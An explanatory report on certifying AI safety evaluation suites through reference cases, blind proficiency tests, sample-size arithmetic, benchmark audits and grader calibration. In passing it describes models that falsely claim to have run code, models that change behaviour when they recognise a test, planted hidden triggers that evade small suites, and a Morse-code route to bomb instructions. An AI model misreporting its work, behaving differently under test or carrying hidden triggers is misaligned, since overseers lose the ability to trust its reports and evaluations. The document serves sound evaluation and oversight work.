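# Certifying AI safety evaluation suites with reference cases and blind proficiency tests

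## What it means to certify an evaluation suite

An AI safety evaluation suite is a set of tests that developers, governments and outside evaluators run on an AI model to find out whether it can do dangerous things or tends to do them. An independent party certifies a suite by attesting, based on evidence, that the suite detects what its makers claim. The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe.

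Suppose an evaluator uses a suite of 500 requests to test whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb. The model refuses all 500, and the evaluator reports no dangerous behaviour. The model may be safe in this respect, or it may be unsafe in a way the suite cannot detect. The result would be 0 out of 500 in either case. Something very close to this has happened in practice. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities, cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. A suite of plain-English requests would have missed the fault, however many requests it contained.

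To tell a safe model from a suite that can't detect unsafe behavior, evaluators can test the suite on a case with a known correct result. If the suite also returns 0 out of 500 on a model that researchers deliberately trained to give bomb instructions, the zero on the ordinary model is very little evidence that it is safe.

### The parts of a suite

A suite has four parts, and each can produce a false zero. The test items are the prompts, tasks or simulated situations that the model faces. The harness is the software that presents the items, gives the model any tools it needs, such as a web browser, and records what it does. The grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, decides whether each output passes. Finally, a set of rules turns the graded outputs into a safety finding, for example by counting three or more harmful answers in 500 as a failure.

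In the bomb example, the items might all be in English, the harness might cut replies off before the instructions begin, or the grader might mark a reply as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even though a recipe follows. People often use "benchmark" to mean only the items and the scoring. A certificate that covered only those would miss a good share of the failures, so it should cover the whole suite, in a stated configuration.

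### Three questions that need different tests

A clean result supports a claim about a model only if the method can detect the property, the evaluator applied the method correctly, and the model actually passed. These conditions are easy to confuse because a single number seems to establish all three.

The makers of a suite test whether it can detect a property by running it on cases with known answers, some that have the property and some that lack it. Evaluators must also apply the suite correctly. Two teams with the same suite can reach different findings because one of them set up the harness badly or gave the model too few attempts. To check for such errors, someone outside the team has to give the team cases and compare its findings with the answers. In an ordinary evaluation, evaluators ask only whether the model passes, and assume that the suite works and that they have applied it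 correctly.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, discuss the outside evaluators that several US states have begun to write into law. They distinguish an evaluator's competence in applying a method from the method's validity, meaning whether it supports the conclusions people draw from it. They point to fields that already review validity separately. In forensic science, "scientific foundation reviews" examine the empirical support for an examination method, including the conditions under which it stops working. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on computer models of reactor accidents calls for comparing the models' predictions with experimental data. In either field, an analyst could follow a flawed procedure exactly and still reach a wrong conclusion. Similarly, a skilled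 team using an AI evaluation suite that cannot detect a problem will miss it every time, and the consistent results may look reassuring.

### The laboratory example

Clinical laboratories face all three questions when they measure blood sugar. The reading from a patient's sample doesn't show whether the analyser is accurate, so the laboratory also measures serum whose glucose concentration another body has established. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplies one such material, SRM 965c, for validating measurement methods (NIST, 2025). It is frozen human serum at four glucose levels. If the analyser's readings match the certified values at all four levels, within the stated uncertainty, the method works over that range. If the readings are correct at the low levels but drift at the high ones, the laboratory knows where its results stop being usable.

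NIST has the highest confidence in the accuracy of the certified figure. The certificate for the previous version of the serum warns that the material might not behave like natural serum in every routine procedure, because technicians had modified pooled serum to reach the target concentrations. NIST knew of no such trouble with earlier lots. Similarly, models with planted flaws might not behave like models with natural flaws when they are used to test an evaluation suite.

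A laboratory that measures a reference serum knows what it is measuring and can take extra care. In a proficiency test, an outside organiser sends samples to several laboratories and compares their reported measurements with the value it holds. In a blind proficiency test, the sample is disguised as ordinary work, so nobody at the laboratory knows when to take extra care.

These ideas apply to AI under slightly different names. A reference case is any test object whose correct result someone knows in advance. It can be a single item with a settled answer, a transcript for a grader to judge, or a whole model with a measured property. A case's assigned value is the result it should give, stated with its uncertainty. A proficiency test for AI evaluators is an outside check of how well they perform on cases whose answers the organiser knows or establishes.

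The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for two of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publishes the three standards that a reader will keep meeting:

- ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), is for the laboratories that do the testing.
- ISO 17034, *General requirements for the competence of reference material producers* (2016), is for the makers of materials such as the glucose serum.
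- ISO/IEC 17043, *Conformity assessment* (2023), is for the organisations that run proficiency tests.

None of them concerns AI in particular, but some of their definitions are useful here. ISO/IEC 17025 defines validation as showing that the requirements a method meets are adequate for an intended use. Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. Each use needs its own validation, so a suite that works on chatbots needs to be validated again before anyone relies on it for agents that operate a computer. ISO 17034 allows the property of a reference material to be qualitative, such as the identity of a species, with the uncertainty given as a probability. An assigned value therefore does not have to be a quantity, and could be a statement such as "this model has a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour".

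ISO/IEC 17043 also distinguishes testing laboratories from evaluating methods, which creates a problem for AI. When several laboratories measure the same samples to evaluate a method, the exercise does not usually count as a proficiency test, because the laboratories' competence has to be established beforehand. AI evaluation has few evaluators of proven competence to test the suites and few suites of proven validity to test the evaluators, whereas chemists can rely on one to check the other. Reference models can help with this circularity because the correct answer is known from how the model was built, but only if the builders can show, without using the suite under test, that the model has the property they planted.

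### Certification and accreditation

Certification and accreditation have fixed meanings in the standards world, but discussions of AI often swap them. The older ISO definition, given in *What is certification?* (2021) from the former International Accreditation Forum (IAF), describes certification as a third party's attestation about products, processes, systems or persons. The 2020 definition covers any object of conformity assessment except accreditation, and is reproduced in the glossary entry *Certification* from Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure association. Gaia-X's *Accreditation* defines that term as a third party's attestation that an organisation is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific assessment activities.

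For AI this means that a suite can receive a certificate, and an organisation that evaluates models can receive accreditation for a named kind of work. Individual evaluators can also receive certificates, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a professional credential for them that is renewed periodically. ISO 17034 uses "certification" for reference materials, which can mislead. A certified serum has a certified value, but the certificate does not cover the laboratory that uses it.

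An attestation requires criteria and a body to apply them. Kalkar and colleagues find that neither currently exists for AI evaluators.

### What makes AI a harder object to measure

The properties that safety suites look for, such as deception or a willingness to help with an attack, lack the kind of agreed definition that glucose has in chemistry. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of existing benchmarks, contrasts them with thermometers, whose scales rest on physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Only 79 of the benchmarks in the review, or 38%, explicitly ground their definitions in an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. Even these are weaker reference points than the freezing point of water, because a framework records what one group of people agreed on, and another group may not accept it. The review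 also describes safety scores as proxies of proxies, because a benchmark's makers turn an abstract concept into prompts or scenarios and then reduce the model's behaviour in them to a number. Either step can lose part of the concept. In addition, 68% of the benchmarks use isolated single-turn exchanges, which is not how people use AI systems where safety matters most.

ISO 17034 defines an "operationally defined measurand" as a quantity that exists only by reference to a documented and widely accepted procedure, so results are comparable only if they come from that procedure. Crude fibre in food is one of its examples. Most safety scores are similar. A "deception rate" depends on how one suite's items and grader define deception, so a rate from another suite may measure something else. But food chemists have a widely accepted procedure, and AI evaluators don't yet. Until they do, a certificate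 will probably have to name a behaviour narrow enough for independent graders to agree on when they see it, and avoid broader terms such as "deception".

An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which a blood sample cannot do. This threatens reference cases as much as ordinary evaluations.

AI developers also release new model versions every few months, and each may differ from the last in ways that matter to the suite. By contrast, NIST's 2025 serum, the fourth in its series, is used to measure the same sugar as the first. Kalkar and colleagues would tie every finding about a model to the version that the evaluator examined and require a fresh review once an updated version goes into use. The suite has a similar problem, because evidence that it caught a flaw in last year's models is weaker evidence that it will catch the flaw in this year's.

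### The Singapore Consensus on measurement

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) has a section on metrology, the science of measurement. It says that researchers have only recently begun to study metrology in connection with AI risk, and that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It distinguishes three weaknesses. Internal validity is poor when a test picks up artefacts of test-taking instead of a real capability. External validity is poor when results do not carry over to the settings in which people use the system. Construct validity is poor when a score fails to capture an abstract concept such as deception or power-seeking. The paper adds that evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experimental design, and concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

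Reference cases help most with internal validity, since a test that responds to artefacts will tend to misjudge a case whose answer is known. They help less with the other two kinds of validity. For example, when developers plant "deception" in a model, they rely on their own idea of what deception is. If that idea is wrong, the suite can pass its check while measuring the wrong thing.

The Singapore meeting reconvened in May 2026, and its revised text still states that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability. The text no longer has a separate section on metrology, but it adds more practical guidance. Evaluation reports, it says, should document the system version, the environment, the task specification, the success criteria, the procedure for drawing out the model's abilities and the assumptions that link observed behaviour to risk. A certificate would have to specify nearly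 the same things. The contributors also gave independent testers a role in turning safety research into repeatable methods and certification schemes. They noted that models' awareness of being tested had already confounded some evaluations, a problem the 2025 section on metrology did not mention.

No one has settled who would do for evaluation suites what NIST does for blood sugar. In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the UK's National Physical Laboratory offers standard data sets, methods for stating uncertainty, and testing. It considers ongoing conformity assessment of AI algorithms probably outside the remit of national metrology institutes, and would leave that to regulators or specialist bodies. Comparison between evaluators has begun. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviewed the joint testing exercises published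 by the international network of government AI safety institutes and found three: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on multilingual testing and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. It found none after that. As of late 2026, nobody appears to run a complete certification scheme for evaluation suites, though the parts of one exist as experiments and proposals.

Whoever wants a suite certified first writes down what it must detect and how often it may err, then checks the items, answer keys and graders. The next step is to try the suite on reference models and check whether those results hold for ordinary models. The evaluators then take blind tests and are compared with one another. Part of the work has to start over when new model versions appear. A certificate can be issued only after all these steps, and it must state its limits.

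## Stating what the suite must detect and how many test cases that takes

The claim that a suite "detects deception" is too vague for a test to prove wrong, because it doesn't specify what counts as deception, how often a model must do it, or which models the suite works on. Checking the claim also requires examples already known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, because they cannot yet label enough cases with confidence. They think the proposed workarounds are valuable but probably insufficient alone.

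A narrower behaviour is easier to work with. Some language models claim to have run a piece of code when they had no way to run anything. A grader can settle each instance by comparing the reply with the harness's record of what the model did, and nobody has to decide whether the model meant to deceive. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied this behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with public weights. A testable claim about it might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

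> The suite tests chat models without code tools on 500 coding requests from a named pool. It flags at least 90% of the models that falsely claim to have run code in 2% or more of their replies, and at most 5% of the models that do so in 0.1% or fewer. Both figures hold with 95% confidence.

The claim specifies a pool of requests because the same model can have a rate of zero on one pool and a high rate on another. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of the behaviour on their own test prompts before they fine-tuned Qwen, although other researchers had used a large automated search to find prompts that triggered it.

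The phrase "without code tools" limits the claim to one setting, because each use of a suite needs its own validation. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also ties validity to the configuration, so a developer who replaces the grader has to test the suite again.

Naming one behaviour at a time also keeps a good average from hiding a bad result. The US Geological Survey's *Organic Blind Sample Project* counts a laboratory method's errors separately for each compound. One method missed acetaminophen in 1 of the 55 samples that contained it and never reported it in the 31 that did not. The same method missed acyclovir, an antiviral drug, in 7 of the 35 samples that contained it and falsely reported it in 16 of the 47 that did not. A general claim that the method "detects pharmaceuticals" would hide its high error rates for acyclovir.

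The claim should also specify what it leaves out. Of the 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, only 72 specify which risks they do not cover. The example claim leaves out models that misbehave in more than 0.1% but less than 2% of replies, so neither flagging nor passing them counts as an error. Without that gap, the suite would have to separate a model at 1.99% from one at 2.01%, which it could not do reliably with any practical number of requests.

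### Sensitivity, specificity and the detection limit

The 90% in the claim is a sensitivity, the share of bad cases that the suite flags. The 5% is a false alarm rate, so the specificity, the share of good cases it leaves unflagged, is at least 95%. Neither figure means much without the other, since a suite that flags every case has a sensitivity of 100%. In *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) make the same point about inspectors who look for cracks in NASA's spacecraft parts, and they want the test plan to set the limit on false calls. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a paper on grading the independence of audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) say auditors should report sensitivity and specificity "together or not at all".

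The detection limit is the weakest form of the behaviour that the suite catches reliably. "Reliably" needs a number, and aircraft engineers have a convention for it. Inspectors can't be certain of finding a crack of any practical size, so engineers customarily quote the size that an inspection finds 90% of the time, according to AFGROW's online handbook of damage-tolerant design. For an AI model, the rate of the behaviour can replace crack size.

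The limit can be partly calculated. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its replies, and the suite flags it for even one bad reply out of n, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 500 requests, that chance reaches 90% when p is about 0.46%. If the suite flags a model only after three bad replies, the limit rises to about 1.1%. If the grader also misses half of the bad replies, the limit doubles to about 2.1%, and the suite can no longer meet the example claim of 90% detection at 2%.

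Reviewers who miss violations also have to read more transcripts. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), to show that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain a violation, reviewers need to read about 59 without finding one if they catch nearly every violation, and about 119 if they miss half.

A clean result is almost uninformative when the harm rate is well below the detection limit. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains a trigger, and one request in a million contains it. A suite of 500 requests then has at most a 0.05% chance of including the trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls an evaluator in this position statistically blind, and proves that choosing each request based on earlier replies cannot raise the chance above the number of requests times the trigger rate. According to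 *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), more varied prompts do not help either as long as the harm rate stays below a minimum that depends on the budget. A stricter scoring rule can help because it counts borderline replies as harmful, which raises the harm rate that the suite has to detect.

### How many bad cases

The arithmetic above assumes that the requests bring out the behaviour at the expected rate and that the grader recognises it. To check both assumptions, testers have to run the suite on models for which the correct result is already known. From here on, each model counts as one case, however many replies it gives.

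A suite with sensitivity s has probability s^n of flagging every one of n bad models. To claim at least 90% sensitivity with 95% confidence after such a perfect run, testers need enough models that a suite with 90% sensitivity would flag them all no more than 5% of the time. This requires 0.9^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29 models. For 95% sensitivity, the same formula gives 58.4, or 59 models.

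If the plan allows one miss, the testers must add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none, so the condition becomes s^n + n(1 − s)s^(n−1) ≤ 0.05. For 90% sensitivity, the test then needs 46 models.

| Sensitivity to show, at 95% confidence | No misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

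NASA's standard for crack inspection uses the same figure. Koshti and colleagues explain that an inspector must prove 90% detection at 95% confidence on at least 29 specimens, all with flaws of one target size. This shows whether the inspector can find flaws of that size, but not how small a flaw the inspector can detect. To determine that, NASA accepts a second method that uses 40 to 60 flaws of varying sizes. The AI equivalent would be a set of models that misbehave at different rates, some below and some above the suspected detection limit.

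Twenty-nine models is the minimum, but a suite with a true sensitivity of 98% would fail a test of that size 44% of the time, because a single miss means failure. The same suite would fail 23% of the time with 46 models and one miss allowed, and 12% of the time with 61 models and two misses allowed. A developer who is confident in the suite may prefer to pay for a larger test.

The testers have to choose among these plans before the first run. Suppose they run the suite on 29 models and it misses one, so they add 17 more, get no further misses, and report 1 miss in 46 as a pass. Readers couldn't tell from the final figures that the testers had switched plans. Each plan is sound by itself, but testers who intend to switch in this way give a suite with only 90% sensitivity two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from under 5% to about 7%.

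The criteria for choosing cases should also be set in advance. For one experiment, Kane and colleagues used preregistered criteria to select seven models with planted behaviours. They filtered the candidates by how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour compared with the ordinary model it was built from. If they had set the criteria after seeing the results, readers would not know whether the criteria had been chosen to suit the models.

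Testers cannot get below these minimums with better statistics unless they assume more about the data. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser sensors for automated driving, has the same formula, and its bound applies to every test that is valid for any distribution of results and never counts fewer errors as weaker evidence. Koshti and colleagues assume more in their method, which is for instruments that give a signal strength instead of a yes or no. If the signals follow an assumed distribution, their tables start at 10 flawed specimens. Testers could in principle use this method for a suite that gives each model a numerical score, but someone would first have to show how such scores are distributed across bad models, which can't be done with a small set of models.

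### How many clean cases

The same formula applies to false alarms. To show a false alarm rate of at most 5%, testers need 59 clean models with no false flags. To show a rate of at most 1%, they need 299. The example claim therefore requires at least 88 models, 29 bad and 59 clean.

The formula can also be reversed to find what a finished study supports. If n clean cases produce no false flags, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives an example from AI evaluation in which the evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, so the upper limit was 13.9%. The evaluator passed because this was below the 20% tolerance the experimenters had set beforehand, but they expressly declined to conclude that it has no false positives.

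In a revised version of their paper, Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a larger check for false alarms, which the verification company Certisyn ran on its own instrument. The instrument raised no flag on any of 60 clean cases, which shows only that its false alarm rate is probably below about 5%. Because Certisyn ran and published the study itself, it deserves less trust than an outside test, although anyone can rerun a sample of the checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that the study does not measure how well anyone audits AI agents.

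### Why related cases count for less

All these sample sizes assume that the cases are independent. In practice, testers reuse cases and build them in families. AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations*, on nondestructive inspection, warns against counting repeats as separate cases. Inspectors who examine the same crack several times learn how reliably they find that crack, but not how cracks differ. Similarly, a suite that examines 10 models 16 times each has only 10 independent cases.

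Different models can also be related. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models for testing auditing methods, but it has only 14 planted behaviours, with four models for each. An automated investigator with basic chat tools identified the behaviour "animal welfare" in 60 of 64 runs and "defer to users" in 17 of 64. An evaluator that catches one model with an easy behaviour will probably catch the other three models with that behaviour.

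Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which related cases inflate the variance of an average. For groups of m cases with a correlation of ρ between members of a group, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the correlation within a behaviour is 0.5, groups of four have a design effect of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 56 models give about as much information as 56 / 2.5 ≈ 22 independent ones. If a suite caught all 56, treating them as independent would suggest a sensitivity of at least about 95%. With 22 independent cases, a perfect score supports only about 87%, short of the 90% in the example claim.

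Adding more models with the same 14 behaviours would not produce the 29 independent cases required. At a correlation of 0.5, a group of models that share a behaviour counts as at most two independent cases, however large the group is, so 14 behaviours can never yield more than 28. Adding five new behaviours with four models each would be enough.

The correlation of 0.5 is assumed, and the answer depends heavily on it. The 56 models would count in full if the correlation were zero, but as only 14 if it were one. Testers can state a cautious value in the plan and estimate the real one from the results. Even then, the formula is an approximation, because it applies to averages and not to the chance of a perfect run. It also does not account for relations between groups. All 56 models in the main AuditBench set come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and whatever makes that model easy or hard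 to examine may affect every behaviour at once. A narrow claim about one behaviour has the same problem if all its test cases share a base model or a training recipe.

Large collections of this kind are new. Sheshadri and colleagues found only a handful of models in earlier work, and a perfect score on so few supports a very weak claim. For instance, detecting five out of five shows a sensitivity of at least about 55%.

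### What a pass means

Sensitivity is the chance that the suite flags a bad model. Someone deciding whether to release a model that has passed the suite wants to know how likely it is to be bad anyway. That also depends on prevalence, the share of bad models among those submitted for testing.

If 5% of 2,000 models are bad, a suite with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90 of the 100 bad models and passes 10. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 good models and passes 1,805. Of the 185 flags, 90 are correct, or about 49%, so a flagged model needs a second examination before anyone acts on the result. Of the 1,815 models that pass, 10 are bad, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is bad from 5% to about 0.6%.

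With the same suite, other prevalences give very different answers:

| Share of models that are bad | Share of flags that are true | Share of passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 89% | 4.3% |

Testers would estimate sensitivity from bad reference models and specificity from clean ones. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a clean model is hard to certify because the evidence that it is clean also comes from searches that found nothing. Kane and colleagues describe their control models only as "believed not to have" the behaviour. Still, testers can improve both estimates by building more and better cases.

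Reference cases cannot show the prevalence of bad models, however many there are, because the testers decide how many of the cases are bad. AFGROW makes the equivalent point about aircraft. The detection rate of an inspection does not show which cracks remain in a structure afterwards unless engineers also know the distribution of crack sizes. For AI, somebody would have to examine a representative sample of ordinary models with a method better than the suite, and if such a method existed, people would probably use it instead. A representative sample would also be hard to get, since there are few frontier models, many of them are successive versions from the same developers, and next year's may differ from all of them.

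*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes weighting benchmark results by the prevalence of harmful requests. For example, if 1 in 2,000 requests concerns self-harm and a model fails to refuse 2.2% of those, about one request in 90,000 would be a self-harm request that the model doesn't refuse. Researchers can estimate the prevalence of such requests from logs of real conversations, but nobody has a comparable log for estimating the prevalence of flawed models.

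Testers could try to estimate the share of bad models from the suite's own flags. In the example, the suite flags 185 of 2,000 models, or 9.25%. That rate implies that 5% of the models are bad if the specificity is 95%, and about 10% if it is 100%. A perfect run on 60 clean cases doesn't rule out any estimate in that range.

For these reasons, the certified claim should cover only sensitivity and specificity for a stated detection limit. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* treats any use of base rates as a new interpretation that needs its own evidence, so a developer who wants to advertise that "99.4% of models that pass are safe" would have to supply that evidence. Without it, the certificate can include a table like the one above, and readers can choose the row they can defend.

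## Checking the test items, the answer keys and the graders

The example claim about false reports of running code needs at least 88 reference models. Building them takes a lot of work, which a wrong answer key or a faulty grader would waste. Testers can find many of these faults before building the models by doing a known-answer run, in which they give the suite inputs whose correct result is obvious.

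### Known-answer runs

If a suite marks a correct solution as a failure, either the task or its grader is broken. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend that benchmark makers supply an oracle solver, a program that solves the tasks automatically. The recommendation is part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which covers tests of AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Running correct solutions again before each evaluation would also reveal tasks that break after release. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section broke because the live websites had changed, and a leading agent's score there came out 28 percentage points too low.

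An empty answer should fail, but it often passes on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts them as solved if the agent leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% an agent built on GPT-4o had scored. Checks should also include random answers, which should score no better than chance (25% on questions with four options).

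Suites that look for bad behaviour are even more exposed to this fault, because an empty reply contains no bad behaviour. If the connection to the model fails, the bomb suite records 500 empty replies and no harmful ones, which looks like a perfect result. The correct output for such a run is "no valid result". Under another checklist item, the harness should detect interruptions and stop the evaluation.

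Testers should also try wrong answers that the grader might accept. CVE-Bench, which is close to a safety suite, tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader only checked the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%. They found another flaw because agents kept passing one attack in trial runs. The agents were supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but they could reach the server themselves over a shared network.

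A suite that tests for bad behaviour also needs a known example of that behaviour. The tester can replace the model with a short script that returns prewritten replies, and run the rest of the suite as usual. For the claim about running code, one script could return 500 replies, 10 of which falsely report having run code, and the suite must flag it. Another could return the same replies with those 10 changed to admit that no code ran, and the suite must not flag it. If the scoring rule requires three bad replies, a script that returns only two can test whether the suite applies that threshold. The replies pass through the harness, the grader and the scoring rule, so the run can also catch a harness that cuts replies off or a log that the grader can't read. It can't show how the suite handles kinds of misbehaviour the tester didn't think of.

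### Certified answers for statistical software

Statisticians have tested software in this way since the 1990s. NIST's *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* is an online collection of 58 datasets with certified answers for calculations such as averages and regressions. Users run their software on the data and compare the results with the certified answers. The makers of Stata, a statistics program, publish their results as a "log relative error", which is roughly the number of digits that match NIST's answer.

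The certified answers have to be more accurate than the software under test. For linear calculations, NIST programmed simple algorithms and carried 500 digits through every step, so rounding could not affect the result. It had no equally exact method for nonlinear regression, so the certified values are the "best-available" solutions, which NIST confirmed with at least two different algorithms and software packages. The datasets vary in difficulty, and NIST included artificial data in some of them to strain a particular calculation.

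The makers of an evaluation suite can copy the range of difficulty by including borderline replies along with obvious ones, but certified answers are harder to copy. A harness's record of whether code ran is about as close as AI evaluation gets to an answer calculated to 500 digits. Whether a reply gives useful help with a weapon is a matter of judgment, and the best available answer is one that several qualified people reach independently. If the makers drop every case on which those people disagree, the grader will perform better on the remaining cases than on ordinary replies.

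### Audits of published benchmarks

Experts can also get answer keys wrong, and more often than they expect. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, whose mathematicians reviewed each problem before release. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI reported errors in about 1 problem in 20. Its later *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in June and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

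A random sample should give roughly the right error rate if the reviewers recognise the errors. The increase from 5% to 42% therefore suggests that the earlier reviewers missed most of the errors, although the set also grew in the meantime. Anyone who reports an error rate for a suite's items should explain how thoroughly the reviewers checked them.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called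 `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

The 59.4% is the share of the 138 audited tasks that were flawed, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. The auditors had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to be broken. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

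OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its recommendation. One person audited the entire set and reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That figure is lower at least partly because it leaves out tasks whose tests are too lenient.

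| Benchmark | Auditor | Tasks examined | Flawed tasks | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16.4% of 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 27.4% or 34.1% of 731 |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | The full set, with AI assistance | 147 | 42% of 350 |

Lenient tests matter more than you would expect from their number. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. In some of these, the model may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the published fix, but in others the tests probably accepted an incomplete solution. The engineers named such low-coverage tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in only 4.1%.

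None of these auditors is fully independent. OpenAI is auditing tests that its own models take, and The Decoder noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in discrediting one of them. Epoch AI audited its own benchmark, which OpenAI had funded.

### What these errors mean for safety suites

These benchmarks measure ability, but people also use the results to make decisions about safety. OpenAI relies on such measurements for decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard partly to ground discussions of AI safety, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. An overly strict test makes a model look less capable than it is, which is unfair on a coding leaderboard but falsely reassuring in a test for dangerous capabilities.

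Safety suites have the same parts as these benchmarks, and any of them can fail in the same ways. Well-funded teams with expert reviewers left errors in a sixth or more of their benchmark items, so a safety suite that nobody has audited probably contains errors too.

The audits do not show how many items in a safety suite are faulty. The coding tasks come from public software projects, where maintainers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not every possible solution. FrontierMath problems are so hard that few people can check them. A list of plainly harmful requests has neither problem, though grading the replies may be harder. OpenAI also started from tasks that models failed, because it was worried about unfair failures. Auditors of a safety suite should start with items on which every model looks safe, since a broken item could make them all look safe.

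### Calibrating a language model as a grader

Suites often use a language model as the grader because people can't read every reply. To calibrate it, people label a sample of replies as good or bad without seeing its verdicts. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives the grader's own sensitivity and specificity, where each case is a reply rather than a model.

The sample must include replies that the grader didn't flag, or the grader's misses will never show up. The sample also needs plenty of bad replies. If 2% of replies are bad, a grader that never flags anything agrees with the human labels 98% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

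The human labels have to be very accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are bad, and the labellers also mark 3% of the good replies as bad. About 49 replies are then labelled bad, 29 of them wrongly. A perfect grader would flag only the other 20, so its sensitivity would appear to be about 40%.

With both figures, testers can correct the share of replies that the grader flags. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. If a share p of replies is bad, the flag rate q consists of correct flags and false ones:

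q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Here Se is the grader's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 12% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated share of bad replies is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%. As a check, if 82 of 1,000 replies are bad, the grader flags 74 of them and wrongly flags 46 of the 918 good ones, for a total of 120, or 12%.

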